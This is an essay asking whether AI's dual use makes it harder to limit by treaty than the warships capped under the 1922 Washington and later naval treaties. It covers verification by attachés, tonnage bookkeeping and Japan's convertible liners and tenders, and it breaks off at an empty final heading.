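# Does AI's dual use make it harder to limit by treaty than warships were?

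## The argument that AI cannot be limited as warships were

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed a series of treaties that limited the number and size of their warships. The first was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and set separate limits on the total tonnage of each country's capital ships and aircraft carriers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller vessels such as destroyers and submarines. Neither treaty provided for inspections. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), explains that intelligence services could work out for themselves what kind of ship a yard was building. The system broke down after Japan pulled out in the mid-1930s.

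A treaty could in principle limit any of several parts of an AI system. The most tangible are the chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres, along with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. In a training run, the chips process large amounts of data to produce a model, following algorithms (here, the methods by which a model learns). The total number of arithmetic operations they perform is the run's training compute, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The finished model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who holds the file can copy it, or run the model on other chips to get answers or actions from it, which is called inference. The last part is the applications, such as a chat service, a coding assistant or a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, which may all use the same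 weights.

People often argue that no treaty can limit AI the way the naval treaties limited battleships, because the same chips, models and methods have both civilian and military uses.

### Dual use, distinguishability and integration

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. A lorry, for example, can carry furniture or soldiers. Vaynman and Volpe point out that nearly every technology is dual use, so the label alone is of little help to a treaty negotiator. They replace it with two measures.

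Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Small drones are hard to distinguish because one that films weddings can look like one that scouts for an infantry platoon. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how much its military and civilian production differ, how its owners deploy it, and how long it would take to convert from civilian to military use.

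Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Aeroplanes are highly integrated because airlines, freight companies and air forces all depend on them for many different jobs.

Both measures affect verification, which is how treaty parties check that others comply. Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to spot, so the parties need to inspect more closely. Close inspection does more damage when integration is high, because an inspector who comes to check one thing learns about others. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory builds no armed drones might learn the design of a valuable commercial power system, or get a good idea of how many military drones the country could build in a war.

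### The argument in steps

The argument has three steps.

1. A numerical limit needs an object to count, and that object has to be military.
2. AI offers no such object, because its chips, training runs, algorithms and model weights all serve civilian as well as military ends.
3. So a limit on AI either burdens the civilian economy, if it covers everything, or covers only military AI, in which case states evade it under civilian cover.

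The battleship is the model for step 1. Shipping lines had no use for large-calibre guns and heavy armour, so a government could give up battleships without giving up anything its merchants wanted. The ships were also few and easy to spot. The negotiators of 1922 could list by name the ones to scrap, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, notes in a footnote.

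*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives the fullest support for step 2. Hickey, an OpenAI employee, examines foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and finds a dual-use problem at each stage of their development. Computing power set aside for climate modelling can run military simulations. A model that assists with medical diagnosis could, with some adaptation, sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. A system for commercial logistics could manage an army's supplies. Uppsala University (2026) adds the most worrying case, in which a military re-tasks a logistics or surveillance model for targeting. These conversions are all easy, whereas older, narrower machine-learning systems were harder to move from one field to another. Hickey argues that general models therefore make another state's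 intentions harder to read.

Step 2 supports the argument only if it means that an outsider cannot tell the military uses of AI from the civilian ones. The weaker reading, that every part of AI has civilian uses, is close to true but does not rule out a treaty limit. Armoured vehicles also have civilian uses, in secure transport, and a 1990 treaty still capped them in Europe. The stronger claim, about distinguishability, could be true of some parts of AI and false of others. Hickey thinks the inputs are hard to sort into civilian and military but regards computing power as the most promising place to try.

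Step 3 poses a dilemma. If a treaty covers only military AI, a government could train a model in a commercial laboratory, for a commercial purpose, and then hand it to the army. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with earlier arms control, rates the civilian and military uses of AI "inseparable". It gives nuclear technology the milder rating of "limited separability", partly because outsiders can observe some uranium enrichment. The paper presents both ratings as qualitative judgements. If the treaty instead covers all AI above some size, governments can't evade it by calling a model civilian, but the limit also applies to companies and hospitals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* predicts strong resistance to this as well, because economic competition would drive AI development even if governments settled their military rivalry.

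The conclusion that no treaty can limit AI follows from this dilemma only if governments would refuse to give up the civilian benefits. Whether they would refuse depends on how much they would lose and on what they fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets thresholds in FLOP for training, which would restrict commercial developers, and evidently treats the danger as sufficient reason to accept that loss.

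### Who holds it

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *AI Dialogue with China* that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." The commentary appeared in early May 2026, the week before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on May 14, and advised the American side to talk but sign nothing.

That sentence rests on two separate claims. The first is that counting a model's parameters, the learned numbers in its weights, gives almost no guide to what the model can do, as the institute holds. The second is that an observer cannot tell a research programme that complies with an AI treaty from one that violates it. The measurement problem has little to do with dual use, since it could arise for a purely military technology. A treaty could also count something other than parameters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) builds a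 hypothetical US-China agreement around training compute, because a very large run needs enough chips and power to be reasonably visible. The R Street commentary does not discuss that option. On dual use, however, Daley concedes that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

The R Street Institute also cites two historical failures. According to the institute, the signatories of the 1922 naval treaty spent about a decade building ships to fit it, but when Japan withdrew in 1934, the others found that they had shaped their navies around limits their rival no longer recognised. The second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a massive scale. The institute attributes both failures to the same causes: compliance is hard to verify, and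 states lose little by defecting. This diagnosis fits the naval treaty poorly, because Japan left openly and better verification would not have kept it in. The Soviet case fits the dual-use argument much better, because a fermenter, as Daley notes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

Washington and Beijing have in practice stayed close to the institute's advice. After the May summit, China confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September, before the leaders met again in Washington, US officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk, and that summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

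A sharper version came in July 2026 from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons open to "count-and-cap verification logic". AI in their view is a general capability, and states compete over what goes into it: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. One model, they write, can draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and help with protein design in the evening, and an inspector would find the same inventory throughout. (By their own account the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that contains this passage, and its ideas came out of a conversation between one of them and the model.)

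Yet Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing. This is consistent with their argument, which rules out a limit that both countries would bear and each could check. A government that denies chips for every purpose has to keep track of them, but it doesn't need to know what the buyer would do with them. The policy accepts the civilian burden described in step 3 and puts it on China.

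Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion from a more systematic comparison of weapon technologies across the modern era. They expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges" because AI combines low distinguishability with high integration.

Some years before the R Street commentary, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. They judged a ban on all military applications of AI "likely infeasible" but thought that states might be able to limit specific ones.

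Scharre and Lamberth argue against a total ban by likening AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI is widely available, so many actors would have to comply, and its definition is fuzzy, so a rule of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas". The nearest historical parallel they offer would be a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Railways, merchant steamships and lorries could all have carried troops, and it is hard to see where anyone would have drawn the line.

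The same parallel gives Scharre and Lamberth some hope. States of that period tried to limit particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets. Several of these attempts failed, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to how the weapons worked in war. They deny that the cause was difficulty in defining a submarine or in restricting civilian use, which the bans did not require. In their 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they add that none of the agreements signed between 1868 and 1936, including the naval treaties, tried to stop the spread of the underlying science and technology. The 1922 treaty capped battleships but did not restrict steel or steam turbines. If this view is right, a battleship should be compared with a particular military use of AI, because comparing it with AI as a whole compares a product with an industry.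 Scharre and Lamberth thus accept step 2 for AI in general but reject it for selected applications.

They do not expect such limits to be easy to check, because a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one and a state could update the software after inspectors leave. They therefore suggest regulating what outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. They also suggest restricting computing hardware.

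Scharre and Lamberth published in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the general models that have spread since make part of their proposal harder to carry out. A rule against one software application is less effective when the same model weights can be used for hundreds of others, which is Hickey's point about easy conversion. General models do not weaken a rule about armed drones in the same way.

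### Two replies

One reply is that warships were never as purely military as the argument supposes. Merchant steamers could carry troops, some civilian vessels could take guns, and Vaynman and Volpe mention that it was once possible to make a metal warship look like a merchant vessel, though it performed somewhat worse. The naval powers still agreed on numerical limits. This is an objection to step 1, the claim that a numerical limit needs a military object. If the treaties restrained battleship building even though other ships could be converted between civilian and military use, then a limit can work despite some conversion.

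The other reply is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons outright, but many of the ingredients, machines and plants that could produce them also have ordinary industrial uses, so whether a toxic chemical is allowed under the treaty depends on its intended purpose. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes a regime that restricts dual-use chemicals while encouraging peaceful chemistry in industry, farming and research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that the model works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use and production is easy to conceal, two conditions that its proponents also see in AI. Fujimoto (2026), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, adds biological, radiological and nuclear controls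 as precedents for separating the permitted from the prohibited applications of a dual-use technology. This reply is an objection only to step 3, the claim that a treaty on dual-use goods must either burden civilian industry or let weapons programmes hide inside it.

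## The 1922 limits on battleships

The argument that dual use makes AI harder to limit by treaty rests on a comparison with battleships. The value of that comparison depends on what the five powers counted in 1922 and how well they could check the count.

The United States, Britain and Japan were on the edge of a costly race to build warships when they met in Washington in November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing to stop work on unfinished capital ships, start no new ones for ten years and scrap many of the old ones. According to Naval Gazing's blog post *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the British mostly agreed, while the Japanese held out for a larger share. The treaty of February 1922 kept the core of Hughes's plan.

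### Tons, guns and names

The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Each power also accepted a cap on the total tonnage it could reach as it replaced its old ships, and each cap was a multiple of 35,000 tons.

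| Power | Cap on total tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons that fit under it | Ships kept in 1922 | Tonnage of those ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 22 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 10 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 10 | about 217,700 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 10 | about 179,900 |

The caps applied to replacements, so Britain could start more than 55,000 tons above its cap. Britain also kept the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the limit for a single ship. A navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, but with a few exceptions no navy could lay down a new one before November 1931. The treaty's timetable would have brought the American and British fleets down to 15 ships each, and the Japanese fleet to nine, by about 1942.

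The treaty lists by name every capital ship that each power could keep, and the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, finished or not. The American scrapping list has 28 names, 13 of them ships still under construction. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) puts the tonnage given up, including planned ships, at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

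Naming individual ships also let the negotiators trade one for another. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, but the Japanese delegates replied that it had entered service a few weeks earlier and that schoolchildren's donations had largely paid for it. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up more of its older ships. In return, the United States finished two ships that were over 90 per cent complete, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones.

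Japan's list is the easiest to add up. It has two ships of 33,800 tons (the *Mutsu* and the *Nagato*), two of 31,260, two of 30,600 and four of 27,500:

2 × 33,800 + 2 × 31,260 + 2 × 30,600 + 4 × 27,500 = 301,320 tons

That left 13,680 tons under the cap, less than half the tonnage of a battleship. Any foreign officer with the list could have checked the ten ships against the names on it.

It was harder to agree on how to measure tonnage. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, and that weight changes with its load. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans objected to counting fuel because their ships had to carry enough to cross the Pacific, while an Italian ship needed only enough for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship would have less of its allowance left for guns and armour. The negotiators compromised on standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its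 crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers, although no ship ever went to sea in that state.

Even this rule applied only to new ships, and existing ships kept the tonnage ratings their own navies had given them. *Nagato Class* (1942), a recognition card from the US Division of Naval Intelligence, lists the *Nagato* at 32,720 tons standard and 33,800 tons "normal". The treaty list uses the second figure. Using the standard figure for both the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu* would have lowered Japan's total by 2,160 tons. The official totals therefore depended partly on bookkeeping that all five governments had agreed to accept.

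### Why the civilian economy hardly noticed

The treaty's scrapping rules in effect list what made a battleship military. Within six months, the owner had to remove the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the aiming instruments, the ammunition and the torpedo gear, among other things. The owner also had to remove either the side armour and the conning tower (the armoured command post) or the main engines.

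Shipping lines had no use for battleship guns and armour, but their fast passenger liners, like battleships, ran on large steam turbines. The limit applied to finished warships, so it did not stop anyone from making turbines for liners.

Most taxpayers gained from the limit. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Hughes's plan would save the United States hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain had just paid for a world war, and Japan lacked the resources to outbuild either Britain or the United States. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the treaties between the wars, concludes that economic self-interest did at least as much as the desire for peace to bring about naval limits.

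The commercial losses fell mainly on firms that made warships. The ten-year break in battleship building, which the London treaty of 1930 extended by five years, badly damaged Britain's private battleship builders, according to Naval Gazing. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had foreseen the problem and argued for slower building instead of a halt.

### Checking without inspectors

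The 1968 study found no sign in the negotiating records that anyone had considered creating a body to check compliance. If one power was caught breaking the treaty, the others were free to stop complying. Navies relied largely on their attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, to detect violations.

The 1922 treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new capital ship, and to give the ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth of hull below the waterline). It had to report these figures again when the ship was completed. The London treaty of 1936 added a confidential yearly report of each navy's building programme.

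Attachés also had plenty of time to notice a new ship. The treaty's timetable allows about three years from keel to completion, and the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Fuso* (1942) reports that the battleship *Fuso* had taken from March 1912 to November 1915. Even Japan's four large cruisers of the *Nachi* class each took four to five years to build, in yards at Yokosuka, Kure, Nagasaki and Kobe, according to Fighting Ships of the World's *Nachi heavy cruisers (1928-1929)*. An attaché who missed a keel in its first year therefore had at least two more years to notice it, and only a few places to look.

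Slow building also limited what a country could gain by leaving the treaty. A country had to give two years' notice before it withdrew. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and its first battleship free of the treaty's limits, the *Yamato*, joined the fleet seven years later. According to Naval Gazing, there is no known case of a battleship that was begun after its country entered a war and was ready in time to fight in it.

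The five signatories were the only major naval powers of the day, since the peace settlement had disarmed Germany and Russia was in chaos. They therefore had no outside rival to worry about. The treaty also barred their shipyards from building oversized warships for other countries, and their governments from selling or giving warships to foreign navies.

The intelligence was often thin. Munson, a US naval officer, writes that American attachés in Tokyo relied heavily on newspapers, the Japanese navy's professional journals and its officers' speeches. Even so, the 1968 study found that attachés rarely complained of having too little information to judge compliance. The exception was a group of Pacific islands under Japanese rule, which no foreign naval observer could visit. American officers suspected Japan of fortifying the islands in breach of the treaty, and some who had scorned inspections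 came to want them. Japanese records did not support this suspicion. Inspectors might have cleared Japan on this point, and their absence helped convince the Americans that Japan could not be trusted to keep its word.

### Ships heavier than declared

The 1968 study concludes that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties. That is about right for the number of capital ships, but it overstates how well they kept to the limits on the weight of warships in general.

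The best-documented cases are cruisers. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number a navy could have, so designers tried to fit as much as possible into each hull. The Japanese naval staff added torpedo tubes and living quarters to the *Nachi* class, whose design was already at the limit, knowing the ships would exceed it. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site, puts the finished *Nachi* at about 11,250 tons, or 12.5 per cent over the limit.

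Italy did the same with the *Gorizia*, which had a true standard displacement of about 11,700 tons. Destinations Journey's *Gorizia on May 5, 1938* reports that an explosion in the ship's aviation fuel tank in August 1936 forced it into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined it and concluded that it was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. This was the closest the treaty system came to an inspection.

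The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American card on a later class of Japanese cruisers, shows how a navy could hide a ship's weight. It lists 8,500 tons as the official displacement and 14,000 as the estimate. It also gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of just under 60 feet and an average draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A box with those dimensions would hold about 15,900 tons of seawater. A hull of 8,500 tons would fill 54 per cent of the box, which is normal for a slim, fast ship, but a hull of 14,000 tons would fill 88 per cent and have to be shaped like a barge.

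If the estimate was roughly right, the draught on the card was too small. Some of the extra weight may date from after the treaties lapsed, because Japan had by then given these ships heavier guns. A photograph shows a ship's length and beam, but how deep the hull sits is harder to judge and depends on the load. Naval Gazing guesses that a navy could hide perhaps 30 per cent of excess weight by reporting a false draught, and that anything more would start to look obvious.

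Japan later hid more than that. In November 1941 the American attaché in Tokyo reported one new battleship of 40,000 tons with 16-inch guns, and a second to follow. The ships, the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, displaced 62,315 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, according to Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024). The Japanese navy had deliberately given the guns a misleading name, and American analysts worked out their true size only from a photograph taken in February 1944, according to NavWeaps, a site on naval weapons. Neither ship broke a treaty, since the limits had expired by the time Japan began them. They are still a fair test of what an outsider could learn. The attaché correctly reported that there were two ships but underestimated their weight and the size of their guns.

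Weapons and Warfare describes an intelligence assessment of Japan's aircraft carriers that contained the same kind of error. The assessment correctly counted eight ships but underestimated the weight of three of them by about 40 per cent.

If Japan had built the nine 35,000-ton battleships that fitted under its cap, and each had been 12.5 per cent overweight like the *Nachi*, the hidden excess would have come to 39,375 tons, more than the weight of a tenth battleship. Spread over nine hulls, it would have allowed thicker armour or more powerful engines but no extra ship to send elsewhere. The treaty's limit on numbers was therefore much firmer than its limit on tonnage. Outsiders could count the ships themselves, but they depended largely on the owner's word for the weight.

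### Five tests for other objects

Battleships were suited to a treaty for several reasons, most of them unrelated to civilian use. These reasons can be restated as five questions about anything else governments might want to cap.

1. **Can it be counted?** The parties need a unit that they define in the same way and that roughly tracks military strength. Tonnage met this test only after they had bargained over fuel.
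2. **Can it be seen?** An outsider should be able to find the object and tell how big it is without the owner's help. A battleship passes on the first point and only partly on the second.
3. **Is it slow to build?** The others need time to respond between the first sign of cheating and the moment when the new weapon is ready.
4. **Do few producers make it?** If so, a handful of governments can settle the matter among themselves, and their intelligence services have few sites to watch.
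5. **Does it differ from civilian goods?** If it does, a cap costs the civilian economy little, and a government cannot pass off a weapon as a commercial product.

A good result on one test can make up for a poor one on another. Attachés who read newspapers could monitor battleship construction well enough because a battleship took three years or more to build. They would have been of little use for monitoring a weapon that a factory could make in a month, even one with no civilian use.

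The dual-use argument relies on the fifth test. A treaty could still cap an object that fails only that test, since outsiders could count it and know about it in advance, but the cap would also bind civilian owners. An object that fails the second or third test needs closer checking than the naval powers ever attempted, whether or not it has a civilian use.

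## Ships built or rebuilt to cross the civilian-military line

One reply to the dual-use argument is that the naval powers agreed on numerical limits even though some civilian ships could become warships. A fast passenger liner could carry guns, and a large one could carry aircraft. The strength of this reply depends on which ships could be converted, how long conversion took and how good the resulting warships were.

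### Warships rebuilt as other warships

The most famous conversions of the period turned unfinished warships into other warships, so they have nothing to do with dual use. The Washington treaty of 1922 required the United States to scrap battlecruisers it was building, but Article IX let each power turn two such ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, "in order to effect economy" (The World and Japan Database, *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922). The United States finished two of its battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and, after an earthquake in 1923 wrecked *Akagi*'s sister ship, the battleship *Kaga*.

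All four ships were warships before and after conversion, and the treaty counted them both times. Each counted against its owner's separate carrier allowance. The two American ships, at 33,000 tons each, took up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons the United States was allowed for carriers. Article XIII barred any other ship on the scrapping lists from being converted back into a warship. The governments saved money by using hulls they had already half paid for, without losing control over fleet sizes.

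The same is true of the *Mogami*-class cruisers, which Japan fitted with heavier guns after the treaties lapsed. Putting bigger guns on a cruiser may upset a treaty, but these ships had no civilian use even with their smaller guns. Only cases in which a civilian ship became a military one would support the reply.

### What the treaties said about merchant ships

Governments had argued about such ships since 1870, when the king of Prussia invited owners of private German vessels to make them part of the navy in the war against France. According to *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907*, a page on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, this raised the question of whether the scheme broke an earlier ban on privateers, private ships licensed to attack the enemy.

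The 1907 *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships*, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, permits states to convert merchant ships into warships under certain conditions. The state must control the ship directly, commission its commander and announce the conversion in its list of warships as soon as possible. The ship must carry the outward marks of a warship, have a crew under military discipline and obey the laws of war. The delegates could not agree on whether a ship could be converted on the high seas, so they left that point out.

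These rules helped other ships recognise a converted merchantman, but they did not limit how many ships a country could convert or how thoroughly it could prepare for conversion.

Article XIV of the 1922 treaty banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. An ordinary deck cannot take the recoil of a naval gun, so an owner who had stiffened a liner's decks in advance could arm it much faster when war came. The negotiators therefore knowingly left every merchant fleet a limited military use.

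The article had three gaps. It applied only in peacetime and only to merchant ships, so it did not cover a navy's own tankers and supply ships. Its term "warlike armaments" also covered flight decks less clearly than guns. Lawyers could have argued either way about a liner with enough height between its decks for an aircraft hangar.

Article XI addressed the opposite problem of keeping harmless ships out of the limits. It capped every warship other than a capital ship or carrier at 10,000 tons. Many troopships and supply vessels were larger than that, so the article exempted ships that the navy used only in supporting roles, provided they had not been built specifically as fighting ships or taken over in peacetime for fighting. This exemption depends on a ship's purpose, whereas most of the treaty's limits depend on tons, inches and dates. If one government meant its 15,000-ton ship to carry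 troops and another meant an identical ship to fight, only the first ship could have been exempt.

The next treaty added physical criteria that an attaché could see, unlike a ship's purpose. Under Article 8 of the 1930 treaty, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, a support ship was exempt only if it also met these criteria. It could have no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no armour plate, no equipment to launch torpedoes or mines, and no means for aircraft to land on it. It could not be designed to go faster than 20 knots.

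The London treaty of 1936 kept this combination of purpose and checklist but relaxed the limits to eight guns and 28 knots. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it also repeated the rule on merchant ships. Each government had to send the others a yearly list of its support ships and the service it intended for each. It also had to give at least four months' notice before altering a finished ship so that it fell into a limited category. These were the most careful rules on conversion in any of the naval treaties, but Japan, the country they mattered to most, did not sign the treaty.

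### Liners counted as cruisers

Between these treaties, the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The American navy came to the talks concerned about British liners. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, discusses the General Board, the senior officers who advised the secretary of the navy. They believed that equal navies would not mean equal sea power, because Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers. The board had opposed any limit on cruisers in 1925, partly for this reason.

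A limit might make the problem worse, because the ships outside a treaty matter more when it allows fewer warships. Suppose Britain had 42 convertible liners and the United States had eight, and that each was worth a cruiser. If both navies had 60 cruisers, Britain would lead by 102 ships to 68, or 1.5 to one. If a treaty cut both navies to 30 cruisers, Britain would lead by 72 to 38, or 1.9 to one.

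*From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), in the American naval journal *Proceedings*, gives 42 as the number of British merchant ships faster than 20 knots that could mount 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones. This made Britain's plan to limit most future cruisers to 6-inch guns look suspicious, because armed liners could carry guns as large as those cruisers had, while an 8-inch cruiser would have outgunned any of them. Papers Past's *American Proposals*, a newspaper dispatch sent before the conference opened, had already reported American opposition to a 6-inch limit because such guns suited merchant ships. After the talks failed, *Time* magazine reported that navy officials had long worried about fast liners such as the *Mauretania*.

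The British dismissed all this. Admiral Jellicoe, one of their delegates, called the armed liner "a landsman's idea", according to Papers Past's *Naval Conference*, a June 1927 report. Its guns would be in awkward places, its crew would be reservists, and its tall, thin-skinned hull would leave the engines exposed. Jellicoe thought any proper cruiser could take on an unlimited number of armed liners. Bower (1928) was milder, writing in a letter to the *Spectator* that merchant ships were useful for patrols, searches and transport but would make inefficient cruisers.

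Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer, larger ones, so both governments had reasons to argue as they did. Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, exposed a weakness in Jellicoe's case by quoting some of his own remarks about converted merchantmen. In Papers Past's *No Naval Race*, Jellicoe protested that those remarks had concerned only German raiders of the First World War. These were disguised warships with guns and torpedoes hidden so well that the officers who boarded them noticed nothing. If so, a merchant hull could hide dangerous weapons even from an inspector on board.

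Evidence from the Second World War gives some support to each side. In November 1939 the *Rawalpindi*, a British liner with 6-inch guns, met the German battleship *Scharnhorst* and sank in less than an hour. Two years later the *Kormoran*, a German merchant ship with hidden guns of just under 6 inches, lured the Australian cruiser *Sydney* to close range and sank it, though the *Kormoran* was also lost. An armed merchant ship was a poor match for a warship, but it could sink one whose crew didn't recognize the threat.

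The liners were not the main reason the Geneva conference failed. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, traces the deadlock to total cruiser tonnage. The British figure was about 608,000 tons, and the Americans would not go above 400,000. Three years later in London, the same three powers agreed on cruiser limits that did not count merchant ships. The American navy's worry about convertible liners had made an agreement harder to reach but had not prevented it.

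### Japan's convertible ships

Japan made the most use of conversion. The 1922 treaty allowed it 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers but counted only carriers above 10,000 tons. The 1930 treaty counted carriers of every size, and the Japanese navy responded in part by building support ships that its yards could quickly convert into carriers.

The *Taigei*, a submarine tender (a supply and repair ship for submarines), entered service in 1934 and later became the carrier *Ryuho*. The navy's 1934 building programme listed the *Tsurugizaki* as an oil tanker, but it became first a submarine tender and then the carrier *Shoho*. Its designers had planned from the start for it to serve in any of these roles. A sister ship became the carrier *Zuiho*.

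The tenders were not strictly dual use either, since they belonged to the navy throughout, but they show how a state can exploit the line between limited and exempt ships. The rule on preparing for conversion covered merchant ships, and the tonnage limits covered fighting ships. No clause plainly forbade a navy to design an exempt support ship with a later rebuild in mind. The 1930 checklist did limit such a ship's speed to 20 knots, and the *Tsurugizaki* could reach 29 when Japan completed it in January 1939. But the treaty had expired by then, so only the original 1934 design could show whether Japan had broken the rule.

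The liners are the true dual-use cases. Three ships of the *Nitta Maru* class, each designed to carry 285 passengers, became the *Taiyo*-class carriers. Two larger liners became the carriers *Hiyo* and *Junyo*. The state subsidised the ships, and for the larger pair the navy paid about 60 per cent of the building cost. In return, the designers made them easy to convert, for instance with room for hangars and aircraft lifts.

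The table compares four of the conversions with the *Shokaku*, which Japan built as a carrier from the keel up.

| Carrier | Begun as | Keel laid | Time to rebuild | Speed in knots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ryuho* | Submarine tender | April 1933 | 11 months | 26.5 | 31 |
| *Shoho* | Oil tanker or tender | December 1934 | About a year | 28 | 30 |
| *Hiyo* | Liner, taken over unfinished | November 1939 | About 17 months | 25.5 | 53 |
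| *Taiyo* | Liner, taken over unfinished | January 1940 | About 4 months | 21 | 27 |
| *Shokaku* | Carrier | December 1937 | 44 months from keel to completion | 34 | 72, plus 12 spares |

The converted ships were much slower than the *Shokaku*, and a carrier needs speed to help its aircraft take off. It steams into the wind so that air is already flowing over their wings before they start their run. In still air, the *Taiyo* at 21 knots gave its aircraft 13 knots less airflow than the *Shokaku* did at 34. Heavily loaded aircraft therefore needed a longer deck to take off, but the *Taiyo*'s deck was shorter. Ships of its class also lacked arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands, and so were unsuitable for a carrier's usual work.

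Ships designed for conversion could still take a long time to convert. The navy expected to rebuild the *Taigei* in three months, but the job took 11, partly because an American bomb hit the ship in the yard in April 1942. The finished carrier, renamed *Ryuho*, had a weak hull and spent most of the war ferrying aircraft and training crews. The *Shoho* went into battle with 18 aircraft aboard, and American aircraft sank it on its first combat operation. Its loss is weak evidence about conversions, because it took at least 13 bombs and seven torpedoes, enough to sink almost any carrier.

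Although the individual ships were mediocre, together they added up to a sizeable force. The standard displacement of the eight carriers from these classes was roughly:

2 × 11,262 (*Shoho*, *Zuiho*) + 16,400 (*Ryuho*) + 3 × 17,830 (*Taiyo* class) + 2 × 23,770 (*Hiyo*, *Junyo*) = 139,954 tons

That is 1.7 times the 81,000 tons that the treaties had allowed Japan for all its carriers. Together, the eight ships could carry about 284 aircraft, as many as three or four ships like the *Shokaku* could.

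These rebuilds did not break the limit on carriers, because they all came after the treaties that bound Japan lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan laid the keels of the three tenders while the treaties were in force, but it began all five liners in 1938 or later, so Article XIV never applied to the liners. The identical rule in the 1936 treaty did not bind Japan. The liners' history therefore cannot show whether a ban on preparing merchant ships would have worked.

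The tenders did give Japan a head start. A foreign attaché who saw the keel of the *Shokaku* had 44 months before the ship was ready. One who watched the *Tsurugizaki* being built saw a support ship for years, then had only about a year's notice of a carrier. The final stage of work on the *Taiyo* took four months, no longer than the notice period in the treaty that Japan had refused to sign. Convertible ships thus weakened the limits by blurring the difference between military and civilian goods and by shortening the time rivals had to respond.

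### How far the reply succeeds

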